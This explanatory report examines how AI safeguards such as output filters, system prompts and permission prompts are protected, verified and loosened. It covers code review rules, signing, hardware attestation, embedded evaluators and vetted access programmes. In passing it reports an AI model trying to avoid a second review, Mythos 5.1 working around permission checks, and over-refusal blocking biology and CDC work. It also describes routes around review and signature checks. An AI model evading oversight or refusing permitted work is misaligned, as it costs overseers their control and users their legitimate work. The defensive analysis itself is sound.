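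When the engineer opens the pull request, a build service runs the tests using its own token. The token needs permission to read the code and report the result, but not to write to the main branch. If it can write there, anyone who obtains it may be able to change the filter, even if they aren't an employee. Restricting the token's permissions is the control that would have most directly addressed the Amazon failure. In its bulletin on the build service, AWS (2025) advises customers not to build changes from untrusted contributors automatically, and to revoke write permissions "unless absolutely necessary". OpenAI similarly advises businesses that run its agents to give the machine carrying out an agent's work a key that can only connect environments.

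Old permissions also accumulate. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* reports that the team behind AutoGPT, an AI agent, found that every tool it had tried and dropped was still authorised. But tokens with narrower permissions would probably not have prevented the Grok edits. An employee made the February edit using ordinary access, and the checks xAI promised after the May edit were also aimed at employees.

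Automated tests can catch what a tired reviewer misses. The safety team could keep a fixed set of harmful answers that the filter must block. With the threshold at 0.95, some of them get through, the test fails, and the engineer cannot merge the change. Another test could confirm that the product calls the filter, so that deleting the call also blocks the merge. The safety team has to own these tests, or the engineer could loosen the test and the threshold in the same pull request.

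A required safety test on GitHub might not block a change even if the test never ran, because GitHub accepts a "skipped" or "neutral" result as satisfying the requirement. Anyone with write permission can also set a check's result unless the project accepts results only from a named app. Tests that do run find only the problems developers thought to check for. A test checking that Grok's safety instructions were still present would have passed after both the February and May edits, because both added text. Amazon released the outsider's code, so any checks it ran did not detect the instruction.

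If the engineer's edit gets through all of this and merging a change also ships it, users get the new threshold at once. If someone else prepares the release, that person can compare it with the previous version, see that the filter's threshold has changed and ask why. In Amazon's case, the change sat in the repository for about four days before release, long enough for such a comparison, but the release process included it automatically. Amazon later said its staff had found the instruction by inspecting the code, but did not explain why that took several days. The person preparing the release also needs to know that the version they checked is the version that ships, so SLSA requires that nobody can move or delete a release tag, the label that marks one exact version of the code.

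The last control is an emergency route for changes that can't wait for ordinary review. If the filter blocks every answer, including replies to people asking for an emergency number, waiting until Monday for two approvals does harm. The open-source project Bernstein allows its owner to push an emergency fix directly when the product is broken, but Bernstein's *Code Review Process* requires a pull request within 24 hours so that the fix is reviewed afterward. Under a similar rule, whoever is on duty could raise the filter's threshold to 0.95 for the night, the repository would record who did it, and the safety team would decide the next day whether to keep the change. Restoring the last reviewed version is usually safer because someone has already checked it. An emergency route would not have blocked either Grok edit, but it would have given an employee who thought a change was urgent less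 reason to avoid review.

### What open-source projects require

Some projects publish these controls as rules, which differ mostly in who can ignore them. SafeAI, another open-source project, makes it the maintainers' job to "approve policy, schema, and security-impacting changes". *PR Workflow*, from the AI agent project ZeroClaw, requires stricter review for code that handles security, tools or releases.

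| Project | Approval for a safety-related change | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | Two reviewers for listed security files | The owner can push a signed change alone |
| SafeAI | Two maintainers, including one responsible for security or compliance | Approved automation accounts can push directly |
| ZeroClaw | An owner's review for protected files; deeper review, sometimes by a second maintainer, for high-risk code | Owners of the organisation can bypass the rules |

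SafeAI also requires at least seven days and a two-thirds majority of active maintainers to change its governance document, which makes it hard to relax the approval rule and then quickly merge a weaker safeguard. Bernstein's procedure for disputes is less strict. If a reviewer disagrees with the owner about a security change, the change has to wait until a second maintainer gives an opinion "or the disagreement is recorded", so the owner can write the objection down and go ahead.

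Outright bans on contributions that remove safeguards are hard to find. Among the closest is the *Contributing* file for botctl, a tool that automates sessions with Claude, which asks contributors to "preserve botctl's safety model first". A maintainer could cite it when rejecting a weaker check, but someone still has to decide what counts as preserving the safety model. An absolute ban would probably be a mistake, because teams need to remove old filters when they replace them with better ones. Cisco AI Defense's guardrail project uses a more useful test, which is whether a change widens the "trust surface", the range of things the software has to trust, without good reason.

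Rules for AI agents that write code can be blunter. A March 2026 version of *Repository Guidelines*, from the open-source AI agent project OpenClaw, tells coding agents not to change files that have security owners unless an owner explicitly asked for the change or is already reviewing it. Another version, in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.MD*, allows maintenance and tests in owned files but requires an owner's request or review before larger security changes. An agent following the first version would not be allowed to change the filter's threshold without an owner's involvement, but one following the second might treat an edit of two digits as maintenance, even though it would greatly affect users.

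OpenAI's coding agent Codex had an instruction that looks even stricter, and a copy survives in core-agent-ide's *AGENTS.md*. It forbids agents to add or modify any code connected with a setting that marks network access as disabled in the sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The stated reason is that existing code often uses the setting to skip tests that cannot run inside the sandbox, so an agent that "fixed" this code would break something intentional. The instruction may help protect a safeguard, but that isn't its stated purpose.

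The companies' statements leave out much of what the open projects specify. xAI promised "additional checks and measures" but did not say how many approvals a change needs, who gives them or who is exempt. AWS's bulletins advise customers on credentials and builds but do not set out the approval rules that Amazon now applies to the extension. Anthropic's June system card describes Claude's attempt to avoid a second review, which implies that the company has such a review, but the card doesn't show how it works. Open projects have a practical reason to publish more, since strangers need to know how to get a change accepted. A company can keep its procedure internal, and the procedure may be good, but outsiders then can't compare an incident against it.

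### Owners, copies and overloaded reviewers

Review protects an organisation from an employee or outsider acting alone, but offers much less protection from the organisation itself. In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions so that the chatbot would assume viewpoints from the media were biased, and users accused it of a rightward tilt, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The company was responsible for this change, whereas it had blamed those in February and May on people acting without permission. More reviewers would have helped only if they were free to reject the change. Under SLSA, the repository's owner alone determines the process for accepting changes. SLSA's highest level makes it harder for one person to subvert the organisation's intent, but does not assess whether that intent is good.

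A project with one active maintainer cannot have two-person review, so its owner must either accept an exception like Bernstein's or stop making changes. Large companies have enough staff for a second reviewer, so they have less excuse for letting one administrator merge alone.

Maintainers also can't enforce these rules in a fork, an independent copy of the repository. The copy includes the owners file, but according to GitHub, the file triggers reviews there only if the fork's administrators give the original owners write access. Someone who wants the threshold at 0.95 can therefore fork the project, change the number and publish the result under another name, if the licence allows it. The original maintainers still control their own release, and users who want the filter can keep using that release.

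Forks can also preserve mistakes. When AWS withdrew version 1.84.0, it asked users to update "any forked or derivative copies" because it could not recall them, just as a developer cannot recall downloaded models. In this case, the code left in those copies did not work.

AI has put a more ordinary strain on maintainers, because writing a pull request now takes much less effort than reading one. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined the public rules of 67 prominent open-source projects and communities in *To Ban or not to Ban?*. They began with the 800 most-starred repositories on GitHub, found 37 projects with explicit rules on AI-generated contributions, and followed links from these to another 30. Two of the researchers coded each project's rules independently and then resolved their disagreements.

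Forty of the 67 mainly accepted AI-assisted work under specific conditions, such as disclosure and a human who takes responsibility for it. Fourteen leaned towards prohibition, often because of uncertainty about copyright. The other thirteen relied on general quality standards, regardless of the tool used. Maintainers in all three groups had concerns beyond bad code. Metasploit, a security-testing project, complained of submissions that looked neat and "did nothing it said it did". A member of the Node.js technical committee submitted a 19,000-line pull request generated with Claude Code, and over 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

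A threshold edit would be easy to miss in 19,000 lines. An owners file that listed the edited file would still send the change to the safety team, but the team would have to find two changed digits and work out how they interact with everything else. Some projects try to reduce reviewers' load before review begins. Jaeger limits how many pull requests a new contributor can have open at once, and Cisco AI Defense asks for one feature per pull request. Yang and colleagues found that half of the 40 projects with AI-specific conditions required supporting evidence, such as test logs, before a maintainer spent time on a contribution.

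These findings cover written policies at prominent projects. The researchers did not measure whether maintainers enforce the policies or whether the policies work, and they did not look at safety code separately. The study is good evidence that reviewers feel overloaded, but weaker evidence that any particular rule would catch a missing safeguard.

Projects can also use AI to help with review. GitHub describes one team whose test system launches eight agents on each pull request it examines. The results are good, but because of the high cost, the team now uses it only for very small or very large changes. ZeroClaw welcomes AI-assisted contributions and reviews but leaves final responsibility for a merge with people. For high-risk code, its reviewers also check that the human author can explain how the change behaves and how much damage it could do. An author who pasted in a passing test result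 for the new threshold without knowing which answers that threshold would let through should fail this check.

Other projects leave the final step to a person. NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit for adding safeguards to chatbots, and its *AGENTS.md* tells agents to draft text for a person to submit and never to open pull requests themselves. Hermetic's *AI Policy* accepts AI-written patches but tells contributors to run the security tests if a model wrote a guard. Apache Magpie's *RFC-AI-0004* proposes that a maintainer confirm each agent change that outsiders can see, with no standing approvals or "yes to all". Confirming each change is a sensible precaution, although a maintainer who has to confirm hundreds a day may stop reading them.

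An AI reviewer does not count towards SLSA's two-person requirement, because SLSA defines a trusted person as a human. An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot" from the requirement, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. This condition suits a simple program that copies files between repositories, but it is much harder to apply to a language model, because a contributor may be able to influence the model through the text of the change it is reviewing.

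## How can anyone check that a running system still has its safety layer?

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that controlled Grok's reply bot on X. The bot was soon posting Nazi references, sometimes without prompting from users. xAI later blamed the update and removed the code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. eWeek reports that the update added instructions to the bot's prompt, including one to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct.

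After the unauthorised edit in May, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts. But Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness did not appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public repository by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

xAI published the new prompt after the July episode, but the public copy may have fallen behind again. In September 2026 SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself on GitHub, listed the prompt repository as last updated on 18 November 2025, although it had updated three other repositories that month. Perhaps the prompts had stayed the same for ten months, but this is unlikely for a product still in development.

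Most developers publish less than this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight developers in late 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their leading models. Anthropic's prompts covered its website and mobile apps but not its API, and left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

Even a complete and current prompt would not show everything that shapes a model's behaviour. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* concludes from the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 that a company can alter a model's behaviour while it runs without changing the weights or its published principles. The company could do so for one political party or even one person. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* argues that safety assessments must at least test a system's outputs. This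 is a sensible minimum, but a tester might never trigger a change aimed at a small group of users.

### Hashes, signatures and records of origin

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different one. Finding another file that matches a given hash would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same model by comparing 64 characters.

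A hash doesn't show who made the file. Someone who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this with two keys, one that the developer keeps private and one that it publishes. Signing software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid one. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically checks downloaded files for damage using checksums, a simple use of hashes. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, customers have to run a separate signature check to confirm that NVIDIA published the model.

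A model usually consists of many files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed a common way to sign them all at once. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced it in April 2025. The software hashes each file and writes the file's path and hash into a list called a manifest, which the developer then signs (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). Developers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free signing service that links a signature to an identity such as a work account. In an example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a user enters the identity they expect and checks the model against it.

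Google (2025), one of the project's partners, says the project aims to confirm that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. Trained refusals are in the weights, so a model with its refusals removed would fail the check if someone passed it off as the original. The signature doesn't cover filters and system prompts unless the developer packages them with the weights.

A signature shows who approved a file but not how it was built. Provenance records add that information, and SLSA, the supply-chain standard, grades them in a separate track for builds. Build Level 1 requires a record of how the software was built. At Level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs that record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key away from the developer's build steps, which makes the record much harder to forge. A company could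 use such records to reject a filter that someone had built on a laptop. The records would not have stopped the bad Amazon Q release, because Amazon's system built it from Amazon's own repository.

A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software, now have fields for AI models and datasets. To be useful for checking the safety layer, the list also needs to include the safeguards, with the version and hash of each filter and of the system prompt. Anyone comparing the lists for two releases could then see if a filter had disappeared, although the list's author can still leave components out. OpenSSF plans to add information such as training data sources, model version and hardware to model signatures, but filters and prompts are not among its examples.

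A deployment gate is a program that uses this information to check each component before it starts on a company's servers, and blocks any that fail. Sigstore offers one called Policy Controller. The gate's rules have to list which components must be present, because a rule that only requires every component to have a valid signature would still allow signed weights to run with no filter.

### One changed setting

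In this example, the company's output filter blocks answers that score 0.70 or above. The company packages the filter with the model's weights and a settings file containing the threshold. At release, it hashes all three files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with its private key. An engineer with access to the server later changes the threshold to 0.95. When the server restarts, the deployment gate hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

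| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the server | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3f9a | 3f9a | Yes |
| Filter | b71c | b71c | Yes |
| Settings | 0e52 (threshold 0.70) | d8a4 (threshold 0.95) | No |

The gate won't start the package. The engineer could write the new hash into the manifest, but that would invalidate the company's signature. Signing the altered manifest with a personal key wouldn't work either, because the gate accepts only the company's key. But the gate wouldn't detect a change to the threshold in the running program's memory, because the files would still match.

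Someone who holds the company's private key can delete the filter, then create and sign a new manifest that lists only the weights and the settings. Both hashes match and the signature is genuine, so a gate that checks only signatures will start the chatbot without an output filter. The signature proves only that the key holder approved these files. xAI's July update would probably have passed such a check too, since the company made the change itself.

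The company could require a second signature from its safety team, or set the gate to reject any package without a filter. Either rule would make it harder for an employee acting alone to remove the filter, but the company's leaders could still change it. Customers can check the files they download, but not the files on the company's servers.

### Checking someone else's server

Hardware attestation lets outsiders check what is running on a computer they don't control. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the machine that even its operator can't easily inspect or alter. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a measurement, and signs a statement containing that measurement. If the program's code is public, anyone can calculate the expected measurement and compare the two. Vanderelst and Winfield imagined a robot that confirms its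 rules with a server. That check would need something similar, because otherwise a modified robot could send the expected answer.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is a large commercial example. The service handles AI requests that need larger models than a phone can run. In the announcement, which Willison (2024) quotes, Apple promised to publish the software for every production version. Users' devices would send data only to servers that could attest to running publicly listed software. Apple would record releases in an append-only transparency log, a public record that it can add to but can't secretly rewrite, because changing an old entry would also change a summary hash that depends on every entry.

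The public log is a partial check on whoever holds the signing key. Apple could still sign a version with a protection missing, but devices would not use it until Apple listed it publicly, and researchers could then find the change. If Grok had worked this way, its apps could have rejected replies from any server whose prompt was not in the log.

Users still have to trust Apple to some extent. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, concludes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple designed the system to protect users' data, not to prevent harmful answers, but the same method could cover a content filter if the filter were part of the published software.

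Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied attestation directly to a safeguard. They were concerned about developers who advertise a well-known open-source filter and then skip it or change it. In their design, a public wrapper program contains the filter and passes all of the agent's inputs and outputs through it. The hardware measures the wrapper first and loads the developer's agent afterwards, so the agent can stay secret. For a message x and a reply r, the user receives a signed statement containing the wrapper's measurement and this value:

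d = Hash(x, r)

The user checks the measurement against the public code to confirm that the filter was in place, then recalculates d from the conversation. If the values of d match, the developer has not copied the proof from another reply.

The researchers built the system for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's servers and tested whether it detected tampering. They changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed statement in 100 and the reply in another 100. The check caught every change. The system made responses 34% slower on average, and the server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for a basic one.

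These trials show that the software works as designed, but they did not test it against a determined attacker. The filter is a bigger weakness. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters in the experiment, identified only 54% of the unsafe content in the test data, so a user could receive a valid proof for a harmful answer that the filter had missed. A dishonest developer could also look for ways past a filter whose code is public. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

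*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests in protected hardware. The auditor and the developer load the model, the test code and the test data, and the system publishes the signed results in a public registry. Users can later check that they are talking to a model that passed. This gives them some evidence about how well the model behaves, although only on the tests the auditor chose. The prototype used Meta's Llama 3.1.

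Cryptography can also show which model produced a reply without relying on special hardware. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at several universities and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a developer first commits to a particular model, then proves that it produced each response. The proof reveals nothing about the weights. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers around 16 million requests of at most 1,024 tokens each. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes.

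The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that producing a proof took about 72 times as much computing as ordinary use of the same model, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof took about 17 seconds. These figures make occasional spot checks more realistic than proofs for every reply. Anthropic suggests that, among other uses, FlashProve could help regulators ensure that companies serve only approved models. It would reveal if a company had swapped in a safety-stripped model, because the weights would not match the commitment. It would not show whether a separate filter had checked the reply.

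### Which safeguards the checks cover

Companies already use model signing. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped lead the OpenSSF project, reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, is also adopting the standard. Methods that check a filter directly are less developed.

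| Method | Safeguards it covers | Use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model signing | Trained refusals; filters and prompts only if they are in the package | NVIDIA signs all its own models in NGC; Kaggle is adopting the standard |
| Build provenance | The origin of any safeguard built as software, but not its quality | SLSA covers software builds; OpenSSF plans fuller records for models |
| AI bill of materials | Any safeguard the author lists | Standard formats exist, with fields for models and data |
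| Attestation with a public log | Any safeguard in the measured software | Apple uses it to protect privacy |
| Proof-of-guardrail | The named filter | Prototype |
| FlashProve | Trained refusals | Prototype, tested on Llama 4 Maverick |

The checks in commercial use are weaker for filters and system prompts, which a company can change in minutes, than for weights, which are harder to alter.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

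Some checks require a person who can investigate inside the company. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that testing a finished model just before release is not enough. Many risks depend on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place the model runs. A signature can confirm that the monitoring software is genuine, but not that it is connected to all the agents.

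METR had some of this access before the recent agreements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A hash or signature check could not have found these weaknesses, because the systems were running as Anthropic had built them.

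In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The first METR team had started by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace.

The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov, 2026) describes the terms in more detail. The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, including customer data, legally privileged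 material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Access to private documents can reveal important details that the public version omits. In a report published in August, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement may have been correct, but only readers of the private version could see how close the figure was to two.

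Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators placing examiners inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants, and also questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published the terms, and METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of the criticism. The banking comparison is still generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

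OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would detect it. OpenAI will give them selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems.

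Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the conditions for publishing them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which lets readers see where evidence is missing.

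The other three groups have different tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors may have missed. It has also provisionally agreed to test the monitors again. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but also publish findings.

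Several AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what Altman promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. An assessor working within that scope would have no particular reason to notice if a filter disappeared from the public version of ChatGPT.

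## Who is allowed to loosen or switch off safeguards?

Developers allow users to loosen many safeguards and publish instructions for doing so. Some exceptions take one click by the user, while others require an identity check, a security audit or a review that involves the US government. An outsider who finds a safeguard missing therefore needs to know who decided to remove it, and where they recorded the decision, to tell whether the removal was authorised.

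### Approval prompts in coding agents

In its manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before running a command unless it recognises the command as read-only or the user has already allowed it. The user can approve the command once or choose not to be asked again about commands of that kind, which saves a rule for later sessions on the same project. The user can also let a classifier review actions instead. Another mode skips the prompts, and users don't have to apply for it, but Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment where the agent can't do damage. In May 2026, this mode still had at least one prompt, which appeared before the program deleted everything on the machine or in the user's home folder, in case the model had made a mistake.

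Someone working alone on their own computer is both the user and the administrator, so they can loosen safeguards without anyone else's approval. In a company, an administrator can remove that choice through managed settings, which the company sends to every developer's machine. Anthropic gives these priority over the developer's own settings, except in a few cases where a developer's stricter value still applies. One managed setting disables the mode that skips permission prompts.

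GitHub introduced the same control for its Copilot assistant in June 2026. According to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026), administrators can stop Copilot's command-line tool and the code editor VS Code from skipping permission prompts, known as "yolo mode". The customer keeps this setting in a repository, so changes to it are recorded in the same way as changes to code. Anthropic lets administrators run an audit script after every file edit across the organisation to record the agent's own work.

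An administrator's lock can stop working without warning. Companies can deliver managed settings in four ways, including from a server and as a file on each machine. If settings come from two sources, Claude Code by default uses the higher-ranked source and ignores most of the other. A company that put its lock in the file could therefore lose it by later sending an unrelated setting from the server. Agent sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud also don't read the file on the developer's laptop. Anthropic tells administrators to check a machine with a status command, which lists the sources in use and the ones skipped.

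The agent has no authority to grant itself an exception. The program enforces the permission rules, so instructions to the model can change what it attempts but not what the program allows. The developers' published norms for their models also rule out such self-granted exceptions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to express disagreement openly rather than undermine legitimate human oversight of AI. It also asks Claude to be more wary of instructions that unlock behaviour than of instructions to be more careful. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, sets out a chain of command in which some of OpenAI's rules bind the model whatever a business or user tells it. It also bars models from pursuing goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown. Developers train models to follow these norms, but training is less dependable than enforcement by a program. Mythos 5.1 sometimes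 worked around permission checks even though Anthropic had trained it to follow the constitution.

### Content filters in the cloud

Microsoft sells access to AI models, including OpenAI's, through its Azure cloud service and runs content filters around them. It lets every customer adjust how severe content must be before the filters block it. Turning the filters partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval, and only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. In July 2025 Microsoft told applicants for its restricted services to state their intended use and to apply from an organisation's email address.

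Microsoft rejects some customers' requests to remove its content filters. In *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, nonplasmic (2025) complained of "constant problems" with filters that were "too strict". Microsoft had rejected the customer's application to have them removed completely.

Customers must apply separately to switch off abuse monitoring, and Microsoft may set stricter criteria for some advanced models. Approval to switch off the filters therefore leaves monitoring on. This is sensible because, once the filters are off, monitoring is the main way Microsoft can learn that a customer is misusing a model. Azure's terms and code of conduct also continue to apply.

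The distinction between adjusting a filter and switching it off becomes less useful as the limits on adjustment loosen. In the earlier chat assistant example, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 left the filter running but let through many answers it used to block. If a cloud customer can move a threshold that far without asking, the approval process protects less than it seems to.

### Vetted access for security work

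Security testers attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. They need much of the same help from a model as criminals, so a filter based only on the request will often block both. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by checking who is asking. When it announced its first pilot, OpenAI argued that defenders needed the new capabilities quickly, and described the scheme as "identity and trust-based".

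OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware, and individuals, companies and governments can apply. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and is open only to organisations. OpenAI reserves the loosest settings on its newest models for Red. In late November 2026, Blue users of its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the same safeguards as the general public.

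In a company, any employee can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI then considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a subscription or signing a contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, the ordinary safeguards stay in place until an owner of the customer's account enables the exception for particular people or projects. In the Codex app, each user then has to switch it on as well.

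Individuals have to prove their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI can withdraw access if the account stops meeting these conditions, and its support staff can't overrule a failed identity check. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts, apologised, and asked those affected to apply again.

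Approved users still have some requests blocked, such as those that look abusive or are too ambiguous. They can't pass their access on to their own customers, and they may test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI's normal data retention applies to them by default, so the company can keep a record of their requests.

Anthropic had a single level of access for security professionals until October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three.

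| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

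Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house testing team applying for Red Team Access must provide proof of the company's security programme and evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates. The company must also confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

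Applicants can fail for reasons other than weak evidence. In October Anthropic said it also considers the nature of an organisation's business, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Mainly serving these customers doesn't rule an applicant out, but it makes Anthropic more cautious.

Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, and by default people review the alerts its software raises. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers can't join. But organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can join and keep that exemption. Anthropic may therefore hold the least data on some of its most trusted customers, although it plans a scheme that would store the data in cloud systems the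 customer controls.

No tier permits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data or physical damage. The programme also leaves the safeguards for biology unchanged. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a violation. It also enforces some limits automatically. For example, a customer on its developer platform that exceeds the user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

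The programme has widened access considerably since June 2026, when only a small group of vetted partners could use Mythos 5. By December every tier included Mythos models, so an independent researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for access and might get an answer in two days. The safeguards still vary by tier, and Defense Access doesn't cover offensive testing. But a programme that admits thousands of people has to rely more on monitoring them afterwards than one that admits a few dozen organisations it knows well.

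### The CDC's refused prompts

Developers negotiate some exceptions with individual customers. In 2025, Anthropic adjusted access for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) after commercial Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The CDC was not using Claude Gov, the separate version for national security users. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident in a later lawsuit with Anthropic. Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved" in emails with the Department of War that began in December 2025.

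The US District Court for the Northern District of California discussed the incident in its August 2026 order and found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the solution. On that account, this was an ordinary mismatch between safeguards set for the general public and a customer's specialist work. The developer and the customer could properly agree on an exception, and they did. However, such an arrangement depends on getting the developer's attention, which is easier for a national health agency than for a small laboratory. With a published programme, everyone at least knows how to request an exception.

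### Safeguards that block ordinary work

Individual exceptions don't help the many other people whose harmless requests a safeguard blocks, a problem developers call over-refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to a weaker model, a figure that Interconnects quotes. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw the switch on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and that another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Some of those refusals may have been intended, but specialists such as biologists may be blocked more often than the average across all users suggests.

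Anthropic later loosened the filter for everyone. The decision was Anthropic's alone, and no customer had to apply. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work (work that could be used for good or harm) in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic explained that it had to balance false alarms against dangerous requests that the filter misses, and that a flagged request would now go to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about biology.

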